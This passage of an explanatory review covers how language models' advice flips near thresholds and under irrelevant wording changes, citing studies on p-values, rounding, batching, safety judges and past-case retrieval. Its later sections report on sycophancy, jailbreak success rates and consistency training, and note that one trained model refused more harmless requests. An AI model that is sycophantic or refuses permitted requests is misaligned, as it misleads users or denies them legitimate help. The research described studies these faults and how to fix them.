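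The models did better when asked which drug they would advise doctors to prescribe. Several, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o Mini, chose consistently, but six of the 12 still changed their advice at the 0.05 significance threshold. Academic researchers who answered the same questions in earlier studies also did better at choosing a treatment than at predicting who would recover. A patient has to take one drug or the other, so even weak evidence for Drug A is a reason to prefer it, and whether that evidence is "significant" matters much less.

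The p-value affects some models' answers even to a simple comparison. In another question, patients in one group of a study lived for an average of 8.2 months and patients in the other for 7.5 months, and the model had to say which group had lived longer. The p-value has no bearing on this, but in 1,566 of 3,000 runs of one form of the question, Claude 3 Sonnet answered that the two averages were no different.

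All of these models are now old, and newer ones may handle p-values better. The researchers tested o3 Mini, an early reasoning model from January 2025, and its answers also changed abruptly at 0.05 on both the prediction and the treatment question. An abrupt change would be correct if the user asked whether a trial had met its preset target of p < 0.05. A good test would therefore include that question too, to check that the model uses the cutoff only when it matters.

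### Yes-or-no answers and ratings

The answer format can also move a threshold. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models the profiles of survey respondents and asked how each person would judge 210 statements, such as whether abortion should be legal. The models either rated support from 0 to 10 or answered yes or no. If ratings above the midpoint count as support, 74.5% of the ratings supported the statements, compared with 60.7% of the yes-or-no answers.

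The gap remained at 9 to 16 percentage points when the models answered with 1 and 0 instead, so a preference for the word "no" does not fully explain it. The models showed a similar gap when they judged 213 news headlines, rating 39.9% as positive on a scale but only 24.6% when they chose between the letters K and L. The word "no" also had an effect, since the share of positive judgements rose to 59.3% when "no" meant the headline was positive.

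Neither format obviously gives the better answer. The midpoint of a scale is not necessarily the threshold for "yes", and a borrower whose case for applying is 6 out of 10 might reasonably decide to wait. For the headlines, Lu and colleagues could compare the models' answers with people's ratings. The models' scaled ratings showed no consistent bias relative to people's, but their two-way judgements were too negative.

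Dong and colleagues found that the median model accepted only about half of the helpful actions. This is consistent with such a bias, although their models could have been cautious for other reasons. If a developer uses ratings to find the right threshold for a chatbot and then switches to yes-or-no answers, the chatbot could tell too many people to wait. People seem to have the opposite bias. Lu and colleagues cite a survey in Honduras in which respondents were 13% more likely to agree when the question was yes-or-no.

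### Advice that hardly moves

Besides changing too much between similar cases, advice can fail by staying almost the same when an important fact changes a great deal. Ross and Lo call one version of this "heuristic collapse", in which a decision that should depend on many facts depends almost entirely on one or two.

Ross and Lo's 1,000 imaginary clients differed in age, income, savings, debt, number of dependants, risk tolerance and several other facts. Incomes ranged from $15,000 to $920,000 and ages from 25 to 75. Older people tend to have more savings in real data, which makes it hard to tell which fact an advisor is responding to, so Ross and Lo chose the combinations to make these facts almost unrelated to one another. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 then divided each client's money among 20 products, such as index funds, government bonds and savings accounts.

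To find out which facts mattered, the researchers trained a simpler model to predict how much money each client would get in each type of investment. For GPT-4o's allocations to equities, this simpler model explained 88% of the variation. They then calculated the share s_j of the predictive weight that each fact j carried, and combined the shares into a concentration index:

FC = Σ s_j².

The index is 1 if a single fact carries all the weight, and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if ten facts carry equal weight. For GPT-4o's equities, risk tolerance carried 88.2% of the weight, which accounts for 0.882² ≈ 0.778 of the 0.780 index. The other facts together added almost nothing to the index.

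The weight of risk tolerance varied between models and types of investment:

| Model | Equities | Bonds and other fixed income | Cash and savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 74.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 57.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.9% | below 29.8% |

Ross and Lo's overall range of 57–88% therefore fits GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano much better than the two larger GPT-5.4 models. For cash, GPT-5.4 gave the most weight to how much money the client could easily access, a sensible basis for the decision.

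A high concentration on one fact can be reasonable. In all four models, the most important fact for tax-advantaged accounts was whether the client was saving for education, and in GPT-4o it carried 84% of the weight. One of the products was a college savings plan, which is of little use to clients who don't expect to pay for education.

Risk tolerance is different because it measures only how much risk a client is willing to take. Financial suitability standards also require advisors to consider how much risk the client can afford. Suppose two people describe themselves as aggressive investors. One is 30, has a high income and will not need the money for decades, while the other is 74, has a low income and will need it in three years. A portfolio that suits the first could ruin the second. Ross and Lo add that people describe their own risk tolerance inconsistently and tend to overestimate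 it when markets are rising.

Ross and Lo cite an earlier study of 32 models that found the same reliance on stated risk tolerance and described it as broadly appropriate. Portfolio theory gives an investor's attitude to risk a central role. That role supports weighting it heavily, but does not justify nearly ignoring how soon the client will need the money.

The clients could describe their risk tolerance in only four ways, from conservative to aggressive. A client who hesitates between "moderate" and "moderately aggressive" could therefore get a noticeably different portfolio depending on which label she picks, while a tenfold difference in income might barely change it. Advice can be too sensitive to one fact and not sensitive enough to another, so a tester who varies only one fact could easily miss one of these faults.

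Comparing clients' portfolios would not reveal the problem either, because an advisor can give many different recommendations and still base nearly all of them on one questionnaire answer. GPT-4o relied the most on risk tolerance, yet its portfolios also differed the most between clients. Any two had roughly 40% of their money in the same products, compared with 50–55% for the GPT-5.4 models.

The models almost never searched the web unless required to, and requiring it had mixed effects. In GPT-4o, the weight of risk tolerance fell from 82% to 42% for cash but only from 88% to 81% for equities, and it stayed at about 75% for bonds. The GPT-5.4 models' portfolios became more alike across clients, perhaps because their searches led them to the same popular products.

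The study tested four models, all from OpenAI. Because the facts were made unrelated to each other, some clients were unrealistic, such as young people with tiny incomes and millions in savings. The shares measure only each fact's importance relative to the others, so we cannot use a low share for income to work out how many percentage points a particular client's equity allocation would change if their income doubled.

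### Round figures

Models may respond unevenly partly because they favor round numbers. Ross and Lo found that between 89% and 100% of the percentages in the portfolios were multiples of 5, depending on the model. Without a preference for round numbers, about 20% would have been. When the models were required to search the web, the share fell to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 models but stayed at 96% for GPT-4o.

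Rounding turns a gradual response into a series of small steps. Suppose the ideal equity share falls by one percentage point for each year of a client's age, and the chatbot rounds the share to the nearest five points. Its recommendation stays the same for four birthdays, then drops by five points on the next. This is harmless for most savers because the rounding error is at most 2.5 points, much less than the 6.5-point variation Choukhmane and colleagues found when they sent GPT-5.2 the same request repeatedly.

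Rounding matters more when somebody applies a cutoff to the result. Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024), in *CBEVAL*, had a model grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100, and the grades clustered on multiples of 5. If the pass mark is 70 and a model rounds every grade to the nearest 5, an essay that deserves 67 gets 65 and fails, while one that deserves 68 gets 70 and passes. The rounding in effect lowers the pass mark to 68, and a one-point difference that no grader could reliably detect can decide whether an essay passes.

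Round numbers in the question can also affect the answer. Shaikh and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, to choose between two stocks, and varied how often one of them made a loss, from 0% to 100% of the time. The probability of a given choice peaked at multiples of 10, when it should have changed steadily in one direction. The model therefore responded differently to 30% than to 29% or 31%. Near a threshold, such peaks can cause reversals, where a slightly worse fact leads to a more favourable recommendation.

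### Numbers that gain a digit

Another possible cause is how models represent numbers internally. A model turns each piece of text into long lists of values, called hidden states, which it updates layer by layer. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, put the numbers from 4 to 20 into ordinary sentences and measured the distances between their hidden states in six small open models.

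Cacioli compared two accounts of how six models represent the distance between numbers. In the first, distance depends only on the numbers' sizes, through their ratio or a similar measure. The second adds a fixed extra distance whenever one number is below 10 and the other is 10 or more, and it fitted better in every middle layer of all six models. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average of the other steps. Cacioli found no extra distance at 15, where no digit is gained. At 100, the effect was 4 to 13 times as large as at 10.

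Llama 3 showed the stretching even though it has a single token for each of these numbers, so the effect can't come only from splitting two-digit numbers into more tokens than one-digit numbers, as most of the models do. When Cacioli used temperatures, the hidden states showed no extra gap at the point where people switch from calling the weather cold to calling it hot, so an everyday category boundary was not enough to produce the effect.

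There is some evidence that the stretching carries over to answers. When asked which of two numbers was larger, five of the six models had a bigger gap between the logits of the two answers for pairs that crossed the boundary than for pairs with the same ratio that didn't. In Llama 3, the average gap was 8.39 for pairs across the boundary and 7.77 for the others. The bigger gap did not affect accuracy, since the capable models were right at least 99.9% of the time. But a shift of 0.62, the difference between those averages, could still flip the advice when the gap between two options is near zero.

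It is uncertain whether the stretched distances between numbers in a model's hidden states affect its answers. Cacioli changed Llama 3's hidden states along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. This affected the model's confidence mostly when done in the early layers, and hardly at all in the later ones, where the stretching was clearest. The stretching may therefore be partly a by-product with little influence on the answer.

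If the effect does affect advice, we would expect to see it where a reading gains a digit, such as when diastolic blood pressure goes from 99 to 100. It could not explain a jump at a credit score of 620, because every score on the usual US scale has three digits. It also does not explain the jump between p-values of 0.049 and 0.051, which have the same number of digits. The models more likely learned to treat 0.05 as a dividing line from the many papers and textbooks that do so.

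### Doctors and round birthdays

People also respond too strongly to some numbers. Shops charge $7.99 instead of $8 because buyers pay most attention to the first digit, a habit known as left-digit bias. Several studies have looked for this bias in how doctors respond to a patient's age.

Marginal Revolution's *Left Digit Bias in Medicine* (2023) describes research by the economist Stephen Coussens on more than five million emergency patients' records. Doctors were almost 10% more likely to test patients slightly over 40 for a heart attack than patients slightly under 40. Doctors use 40 as a rough guide to who might be having a heart attack, although the risk hardly changes in the weeks around a patient's 40th birthday.

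*Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues, 2020) compared US patients who went into hospital with a heart attack in the two weeks before and after their 80th birthdays. Surgeons performed a bypass on 7.0% of the younger group and 5.3% of the older one. Clinical guidelines did not recommend fewer operations from the age of 80, and the two groups were similar in other respects. The researchers found no such difference around any other birthday from the 77th to the 83rd, which makes it much more likely that the drop was due to the number 80 itself.

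After adjustment for the patients' other conditions, 17.7% of those just under 80 died within 30 days, compared with 19.8% of those just over. The drop in operations can't explain the whole 2.1-point gap. Only 1.7 fewer patients in every 100 had the operation, so even if it had saved every one of them, deaths would have risen by 1.7 points. The margin of error is wide, from 0.5 to 3.7 points, and doctors may also have treated the older group more cautiously in other ways. A heart surgeon quoted in PBS's *How the psychology of a $4.99 price tag* doubted that the analysis was detailed enough to tell whether there was a problem.

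The bias does not appear everywhere. *Left-digit bias in out-hospital cardiac arrest* examined 384,200 cases in Japan in which a relative saw the patient collapse, and found no jump in how often relatives attempted resuscitation at patient ages 60, 70, 80 or 90. *Age-related cognitive bias in in-hospital cardiac arrest* (2021) found no jump in survival at those ages among 26,784 hospital patients. When someone's heart has stopped, there is little time to think about their exact age, and the case for trying to save them rarely depends on it.

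*Age-Based Left-Digit Bias in the Treatment of Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma* reports that 50% of patients aged 79 had chemotherapy, compared with 45% of those aged 80. This is weaker evidence than the bypass study because the patients were up to two years apart in age, and chemotherapy becomes less common with age anyway.

*Heuristic thinking in the workplace* (Shurtz, 2022) offers a simple model of the bias, in which the doctor counts the tens digit of the patient's age in full but multiplies the remaining years by 1 − θ, where θ measures inattention. If θ is 0.2, a patient of 79 seems to be 70 + 0.8 × 9 = 77.2 years old, and a patient of 80 seems to be 80. The 80th birthday therefore adds 2.8 years to the patient's perceived age, while each of the next nine adds 0.8.

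Shurtz tested this with records from 11 clinics in Jerusalem. When doctors saw patients they did not know, they ordered basic tests, such as blood tests and X-rays, about 4.5 percentage points more often in the month after the patient reached an age ending in zero than in the month before. Their regular patients showed no clear change. The difference between the two groups was only weakly significant, but it fits the idea that doctors rely more on a round age when they know little else about the patient. A chatbot that knows only what someone has typed in two paragraphs is in a similar position, although it isn't short of time like a busy doctor.

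We also can't tell from a jump at a round age which side is getting the wrong treatment. According to Shurtz, Coussens also found that patients just over 40 were 20% more likely to be diagnosed with heart disease, and that doctors missed fewer cases as a result. The extra tests after 40 seem to have been useful, so the mistake may have been testing too few 39-year-olds. In the Jerusalem clinics, by contrast, the extra tests led to no detectable change in later treatment.

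Language models could have learned similar habits from medical records, case reports and guidelines, but the experiments on models were not designed to look for jumps at round ages. The stretching that Cacioli found does not predict a jump at 40 or 80, because neither birthday adds a digit. A direct test would describe the same chest pain in patients aged 38 to 42 and check whether the advice changes more between 39 and 40 than between the other ages. If the effect is as small as the one in bypass surgery (7.0% versus 5.3%), measuring it with a standard error of half a percentage point would take about 4,600 runs at each age, roughly the number of patients that Olenski and colleagues had on each side of 80.

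## How irrelevant details tip close cases

In an earlier example, casual phrasing moved the loan chatbot's threshold from 620 to 623. In ordinary use, many irrelevant details vary at once, so each request in effect gets a slightly different threshold.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, derive a formula for how many decisions this flips. They assume that a model says yes whenever a hidden score passes a threshold, and that the scores vary between cases and contexts according to a normal distribution. Let D be the share of the variance in the scores that comes from the context. If the threshold is at the median, so that half of all cases get a yes, the share of decisions that differ between two contexts is

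arccos(1 − D)/π ≈ √(2D)/π.

The approximation is accurate when D is small. A context that contributes 1% of the variance flips 4.5% of decisions, and one that contributes 10% flips 14.4%.

These flip rates are higher than most people would guess because they grow with the square root of D. Suppose the credit scores of the loan chatbot's users have a standard deviation of 50 points around 620, and irrelevant details move the threshold at random with a standard deviation of 5 points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the details contribute 25 and the credit scores 2,500, which makes D about 1%. But the number of applicants close enough to 620 to flip grows in proportion to the size of the shifts, so halving the shifts would cut their variance by three quarters and the flips by only half.

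Flips are rarer when the threshold is far from the median, because fewer cases are near the threshold. If one case in ten gets a yes, a D of 1% flips about 2% of decisions. Flips are more common when cases are bunched around the threshold, as they may well be among people who ask for advice. If the users' credit scores had a standard deviation of 25 points instead of 50, the same 5-point shifts would flip about 9% of recommendations.

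### The same items in different batches

Companies that use a language model to grade or moderate text often put many items into one prompt to save money. Xie and Alanwar tested whether the verdict on an item then depends on the other items. Five open models with 4–9 billion parameters judged how harmful social media comments were, whether students' short answers were correct, and how many stars a review deserved, with 2,000 items per task. The models judged every item alone and also in batches of 25, using three random divisions of the items into batches.

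On the comments and the student answers, switching from one random division to another changed 11–22% of decisions. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4%. In four larger models, with 14–32 billion parameters, switching divisions changed 6–15% of decisions.

In one example, a small Qwen model graded a correct answer about the conditions an organism can tolerate. It marked the answer correct when grading it alone and in one batch, but only partly correct in two other batches. The model gave each grade a probability of at least 85%, so a teacher who saw a single result would have had no sign that the case was close.

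Accuracy hardly changed when models judged items in batches instead of alone. Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy as the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen positive item, such as a hateful comment, above a randomly chosen negative one. Batching changed this chance by between −0.033 and +0.010, which would be too small to fail most checks before deployment.

On the reviews, only 2.9–3.9% of decisions changed. The models decided whether each review deserved at least four stars, and few reviews were close calls for them.

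The researchers estimated D at 0.06–0.24 for the two harder tasks, which the formula converts into flip rates of about 11–22%. Because they calculated D from the flips, the match between these rates and the observed ones doesn't test the formula. As a better test, the fitted model also predicted the share of items that would get at least one differing decision across six batches, with an average error of 0.4 percentage points. The actual share was between a quarter and a half, depending on the AI model and task.

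Asking a model several times and taking the majority verdict removes flips slowly. When the models judged each batch in nine different orders and the majority verdict was used, 52–60% of the flips between two random divisions into batches remained. One reason is that flips fall only with the square root of the variance, so averaging the scores from nine independent contexts cuts the variance to a ninth but the flips only to about a third. A majority vote does worse than an average because it discards how far each score was from the threshold. Reordering a batch also keeps the same 25 items together, so their influence on one another does not average out.

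Voting over entirely different batches solves this last problem, but the majority of 15 batches still disagreed with the verdict on the item alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases, compared with 10.9–19.8% for a single batch. Being in a batch shifts the verdicts on some items consistently in one direction, which voting can't correct. Xie and Alanwar therefore recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time. That makes the verdict independent of the other items but doesn't guarantee that it's correct. For four of the ten combinations of model and task, on the items where the two differed, the majority of 15 batches agreed with the human label more often than the verdict on the item alone did.

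### Close cases and clear cases

If small disturbances flip decisions near a threshold, clear cases should flip less. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked models whether a computer could check each condition in a rule by a fixed procedure or whether someone would have to use judgement. Some conditions are clear, such as a requirement to keep logs for 24 months, which a computer can check, or a requirement that a disclosure be "adequate", which needs judgement. Four models agreed almost perfectly about conditions like these, but much less about conditions taken from financial guidance and the EU's AI Act.

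Rhodes then used fixed templates to reword the conditions without changing their meaning. Claude Opus changed its answer for 33% of the borderline conditions and 5% of a control group. The figures for GPT-4o were 44% and 7%. Rhodes cautions that the result depends on the model and the method of rewording, though every model became unstable under at least one method.

The contrast was weaker in Xie and Alanwar's experiment. They counted a model as unsure about an item if it gave "yes" a probability between 10% and 90% when judging the item alone. On the two harder tasks, answers flipped between batches 14–38% of the time when the model was unsure and 6–21% of the time otherwise. A probability from one prompt measures how far the case is from the threshold in that prompt, and another prompt can move the case much closer.

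Safety judges are language models that compare a record of an AI agent's actions with a written policy and label the record safe or unsafe. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) changed the policy in two ways while keeping the record the same. One change replaced a strict rule with a lenient one, for example by counting only clear and significant violations instead of any violation. The other reworded the policy, and three people checked that the new version meant the same.

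Four small commercial models used as judges changed 32–71% of their verdicts when the policy became lenient. Of these 398 changes, 397 went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should have. Rewording the policy flipped 1.1–7.6% more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt. In three of the models, just moving the policy's exceptions to the front flipped 6.4–9.1% more than a rerun. Every judge's response to the lenient policy was several times as large as its response to meaningless changes, so the results don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the two are comparable. But a benchmark that ranks agents a few points apart could still get the order wrong because of its policy's wording.

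Sensitivity to rewording has to be measured against the noise floor, which is how often a judge changes its verdict when the same prompt is rerun. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four judges, but its raw flip rate would have made it look the most sensitive, because it changed its verdict in 6.8% of comparisons between identical prompts, even at temperature zero. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, flipped no more often after a rewording than after a rerun, but it still changed 59% of its verdicts under the lenient policy.

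Clear cases were no more stable under rewording than ambiguous ones in this study. Weng and colleagues called a case clear if people had given it the same label under strict and lenient standards. For Claude Haiku 4.5, rewording flipped 3.3% of clear cases beyond the noise floor, compared with 3.6% of all cases from the same benchmark. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 3.7% and 3.6%.

The likely explanation is that a case can be clear to people but close for the model. The formula concerns the distance between the model's own score and its own threshold. If the model has badly misread a harmless action, or its threshold is in the wrong place, a case that no informed person would hesitate over may fall right at that threshold.

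### Prompt sensitivity since 2023

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that an extra space, a polite phrase or a different order of the answer options could change a model's answer. One of these studies reported that larger models were more stable and that more confident answers changed less when the prompt changed. The result for confidence would be expected if irrelevant details mostly tip answers that are already close to a threshold.

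*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that irrelevant edits still lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, although many people had expected this problem to disappear as models grew. The paper added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and paraphrases to eight standard benchmarks. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level edit, such as a typo or a split word, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Opus and 9.3 points for GPT-5. Paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4 points for Opus but by 5.7 for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and both models have since had several successors.

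Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. They recorded each answer as 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and divided the variance into two parts:

variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

The second part, the variance within questions, is zero if the model gets the same result on a question under every wording, and largest if it is right under half of them. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the remaining 20 right under half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 70%, and the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance within questions is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 24% of the total.

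In the experiment, this part was more than 25% for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so the figures include ordinary noise and are upper limits on the effect of wording. In 63% of comparisons, a single type of edit changed the ranking of the six open models. Rankings also have thresholds, because two models with nearly equal scores can swap places after a small change to either score.

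Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation from inside the model. They compared the internal states that two prompts with the same meaning produce. To a first approximation, the change in the log-probability of an answer is at most

‖gradient‖ × ‖difference between the states‖,

where the gradient measures how strongly the log-probability responds to a change in the state. An image classifier they examined tended to bring pictures of the same kind of object closer together in its middle layers. Language models did the opposite with prompts of the same meaning. In a small Llama model, the distance between the states grew from almost zero to about 70 across the layers, which raised the limit on how far the answers could differ.

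A high limit allows a large difference but does not prove that one occurs. When Liu and Chu forced the two states to be equal at one layer, the answers became less sensitive to wording, which is unsurprising. They tested models with at most 4 billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

### Why average accuracy hides flips

Accuracy stays the same when as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, Xie and Alanwar write the flip rate between two versions of a prompt as

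e_A + e_B − 2e_AB,

where e_A and e_B are the error rates under the two versions and e_AB is the share of cases that are wrong under both. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 30% of cases under each version. If the same cases are wrong both times, nothing flips. If no case is wrong both times, 60% of the answers flip. Its accuracy is 70% in either event.

In *DecisionPivot*, Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2026) found many such cancellations in decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give each one a probability. The researchers changed how questions were presented to 11 of these models, for example by reordering the options, paraphrasing the question or adding an irrelevant sentence. No change moved a model's score by more than 2.2 points, but up to 20.7% of the individual answers changed.

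One model, Kev 27B, changed 4.9% of its answers when the options appeared in a different order. Right answers became wrong in 2.0% of cases and wrong answers became right in 1.5%, so accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. The remaining changes were from one wrong option to another. Kev gave exactly the same answers when the researchers reran the original prompts, so the changes were not random variation.

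*DecisionPivot* also tests the opposite skill, responding to a tiny change that matters. Many of its questions come in pairs on either side of a limit. In one pair, a buyer wants the price plus shipping to be less than 500.84 Swedish kronor. The total is 500.83 in one version and 500.85 in the other, so only the first qualifies. Perplexity's decision model gave "yes" a probability of 86% in the first version and 84% in the second, so it said yes to both. GLM-5.3, a general model that reasons before it answers, got both right with near certainty.

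Across 2,400 such pairs, Perplexity's model gave the qualifying version the higher probability 92.3% of the time, but answered both versions correctly only 74.1% of the time. A misplaced threshold doesn't explain the gap, because even the best single threshold, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, raised the second figure only to 74.2%. The decisive detail usually moved the model's probability in the right direction, but other features of the case often moved it more. Zhuang and colleagues built some of the models they tested and rank their own first, so the ranking should be treated with caution, but this has little bearing on these comparisons within a single model.

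### Patients' tone, names and credentials

Gourabathina and colleagues rewrote medical cases to change the patient's tone or gender, then checked whether the rewrites had also changed the medical meaning. They repeated the analysis using only cases in which most physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions. Each physician saw only one version of a case, so none could give consistent answers from memory. On these cases, the five models' accuracy still fell by between 1.3 and 14.2 points, averaged over the different edits, while the physicians' accuracy did not fall.

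The comparison makes the physicians look somewhat more consistent than they are, because the researchers selected cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. It is still good evidence that the rewrites changed the models' answers for reasons most physicians did not share. The largest loss was 19.5 points, for a DeepSeek model judging whether a patient needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. All five models are now old, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

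Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, compared kinds of irrelevant detail across ten fields, including lending, hiring and healthcare. Their test, ICE-Guard, contains 3,000 short cases, each in two versions that differ in a name suggesting race or gender, in someone's credentials, or in whether a fact is framed positively or negatively ("95% survived" or "5% died"). To measure how often decisions change after trivial edits, they also used 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. The decision changed in about 5% of those pairs.

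Against this baseline, most of the effects were small. Averaged over 11 models, names flipped 2.2% of decisions, framing 5.0% and credentials 5.8%. The effects were larger in finance, where credentials flipped 22.6% of decisions and framing 20.4%, and in hiring, where credentials flipped 10.9%. In one finance example, a model recommended buying a share when the analysis came from a top analyst at a large bank, and holding it when the same analysis came from an amateur's blog.

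That detail may be relevant, because a reader who can't check an analysis has some reason to trust an expert more. Part of the 22.6% may therefore be a sensible response to evidence. The framing result is harder to defend, since the two versions state the same fact. Each finance figure comes from only about 110 pairs, so the true rate for credentials could plausibly be between 16% and 32%.

The low figure for names doesn't rule out discrimination either. A changed name is unlikely to cause fewer flips than a changed comma, so the control pairs probably included more close cases than the pairs with different names. A flip rate also doesn't show which group the flips favour. A consistent bias towards one group can be smaller than the noise floor and still show up in a large enough sample, as when Arcuschin and colleagues found a 3.7-point difference in loan approvals by religion.

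Basu and Chakraborty also tested a setup in which the model only extracted the facts from each case and a fixed formula made the decision. This lowered the flip rate in seven of nine models, but in GPT-5.2 the rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model didn't extract the facts consistently. A formula can protect a decision from irrelevant wording only if the wording doesn't affect the formula's inputs.

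### Past decisions in the prompt

Some companies show a model similar past cases along with the written policy. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested how this affects decisions on 65 close requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims. They chose requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied.

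In one request, a guest wanted a refund from Airbnb because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. The policy covered amenities that didn't work but excluded minor inconveniences. Without past cases in the prompt, the model approved the refund in three of six runs. Other prompts added three very similar cases with weaker claims, such as one in which the shower head sprayed slightly to one side. The model never approved the guest's request when these cases were recorded as denied, but approved it all six times when they were recorded as approved.

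Across all 65 requests, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. The effect fell to 21.8 points when DeepSeek was warned that past decisions might be wrong and that decisions must follow the written criteria. Smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI also followed the recorded decisions, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the largest in the study, showed no clear tendency to do so.

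Changes in opposite directions can again average out to near zero. Recording one set of past cases as approved made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

The facts of the past cases also affected the models' advice, but in the opposite direction to the recorded decisions. When the researchers removed the decisions, all six Claude and GPT models had approval rates for the current requests that were 13 to 41 points lower after seeing strong cases, which clearly deserved approval, than after seeing cases that clearly deserved denial. The models may have been making a crude comparison, since ten minutes of hot water seems like a minor inconvenience next to a flat with no water at all. Or they may have inferred from the strong cases what the current request lacked.

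Unlike typos, past decisions can be relevant, because they help people treat similar cases similarly, and courts routinely consult them. But the instructions in this test were to apply the written criteria, and a wrongly recorded decision is no reason to repeat the mistake. There is even less reason to consider the unlabelled cases, because the strength of another guest's complaint doesn't change how the policy applies to ten minutes of hot water.

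### Are flips in close cases harmless?

Irrelevant details that tip a close case seem to matter little when the choice is between, say, two similar savings accounts. The options are almost equally good, so either answer is defensible and choosing the wrong one loses little, as the formula for the expected loss near a threshold showed. Making the advice perfectly stable in such a case would not be worth much effort.

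But flips do little harm under that formula only if the model's threshold is in the right place. The safety judges changed their verdicts on cases that people found clear, and the medical models moved away from the correct answer on cases where most physicians didn't change their minds. In such cases one answer is wrong, and a patient's tone helps determine whether they get it.

A model may choose between two defensible answers in an indefensible way. If irrelevant details favour each applicant equally often, the result is something like a lottery. But a detail that always shifts the advice in the same direction disadvantages the same people every time. Someone who writes casually may lose little from one piece of loan advice, but the losses add up if other chatbots, or the same one on other questions, respond to casual phrasing in the same way.

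Flips can also spread when a system stores its decisions. Yao and colleagues let a search tool choose past cases from a database, then reversed every decision recorded there. DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the reversed decisions. If a company saves a model's own verdicts and shows them to it later, an approval that depended on a stray detail in a close case could make later similar requests more likely to succeed, even if those requests aren't close.

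Someone who knows that her case is close can also protect herself, for instance by getting a second opinion or by weighing things the chatbot doesn't know about. She loses that chance if the chatbot confidently tells her to wait, and the Qwen model's grades show that a high probability doesn't guarantee the same answer under a different prompt. For high-stakes decisions, an operator could run the request in several wordings and tell the user when the answers disagree. This multiplies the computation needed, and it will miss any bias that all the wordings share.

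## Training models to respond in proportion

An operator who runs every request in several wordings pays for the extra runs, and the model itself stays as unstable as before. A developer can instead try to train the model to be more stable. Most attempts so far use consistency training, which rewards a model for behaving similarly on related inputs and doesn't require a list of correct answers.

### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

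Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models on pairs of prompts. The clean prompt asked a plain question, and the altered prompt added something that should make no difference, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. They wanted to make the models less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with the user, and less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests.

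Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the model's answers. The model first answers the clean prompt. The developer then fine-tunes it to give that same answer, y, to the altered prompt, by minimising

−log P(y | altered prompt).

This loss is zero when the model is certain to give y and grows as y becomes less probable. For the loan chatbot, the clean prompt could be a formal request and the altered prompt could be a casual request with the same facts.

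Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the model's hidden states instead, which are also called activations. It minimises the average of

‖h(altered) − h₀(clean)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Here h₀ comes from the model before training and stays fixed.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would help. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, resisted the user's wrong suggestion on 49% of questions. When they replaced its activations on the altered prompt with those from the clean one, the rate rose to 86%. Training with ACT raised it to 64%. Across the models they tested, ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy about equally, with little or no loss of accuracy.

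BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT. In one test, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 67.8% of the time before BCT and 2.9% afterwards. But the model also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. It answered 75.5% of these after BCT, compared with 88.3% after ACT. Refusing is a yes-or-no decision, so BCT seems to have moved the model's threshold as well as making it more stable. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would correct this.

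In BCT, the model writes its own training answers, so developers can keep them up to date. A fixed set of answers about Carer's Allowance from last year would teach the old earnings limit of £196. A developer who has already taught the model the new limit of £204 can have it generate new answers.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied matching to two other parts of the network. One method matches the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the other matches values inside the blocks that process each token after attention. Both reduced sycophancy more than BCT did on held-out questions.

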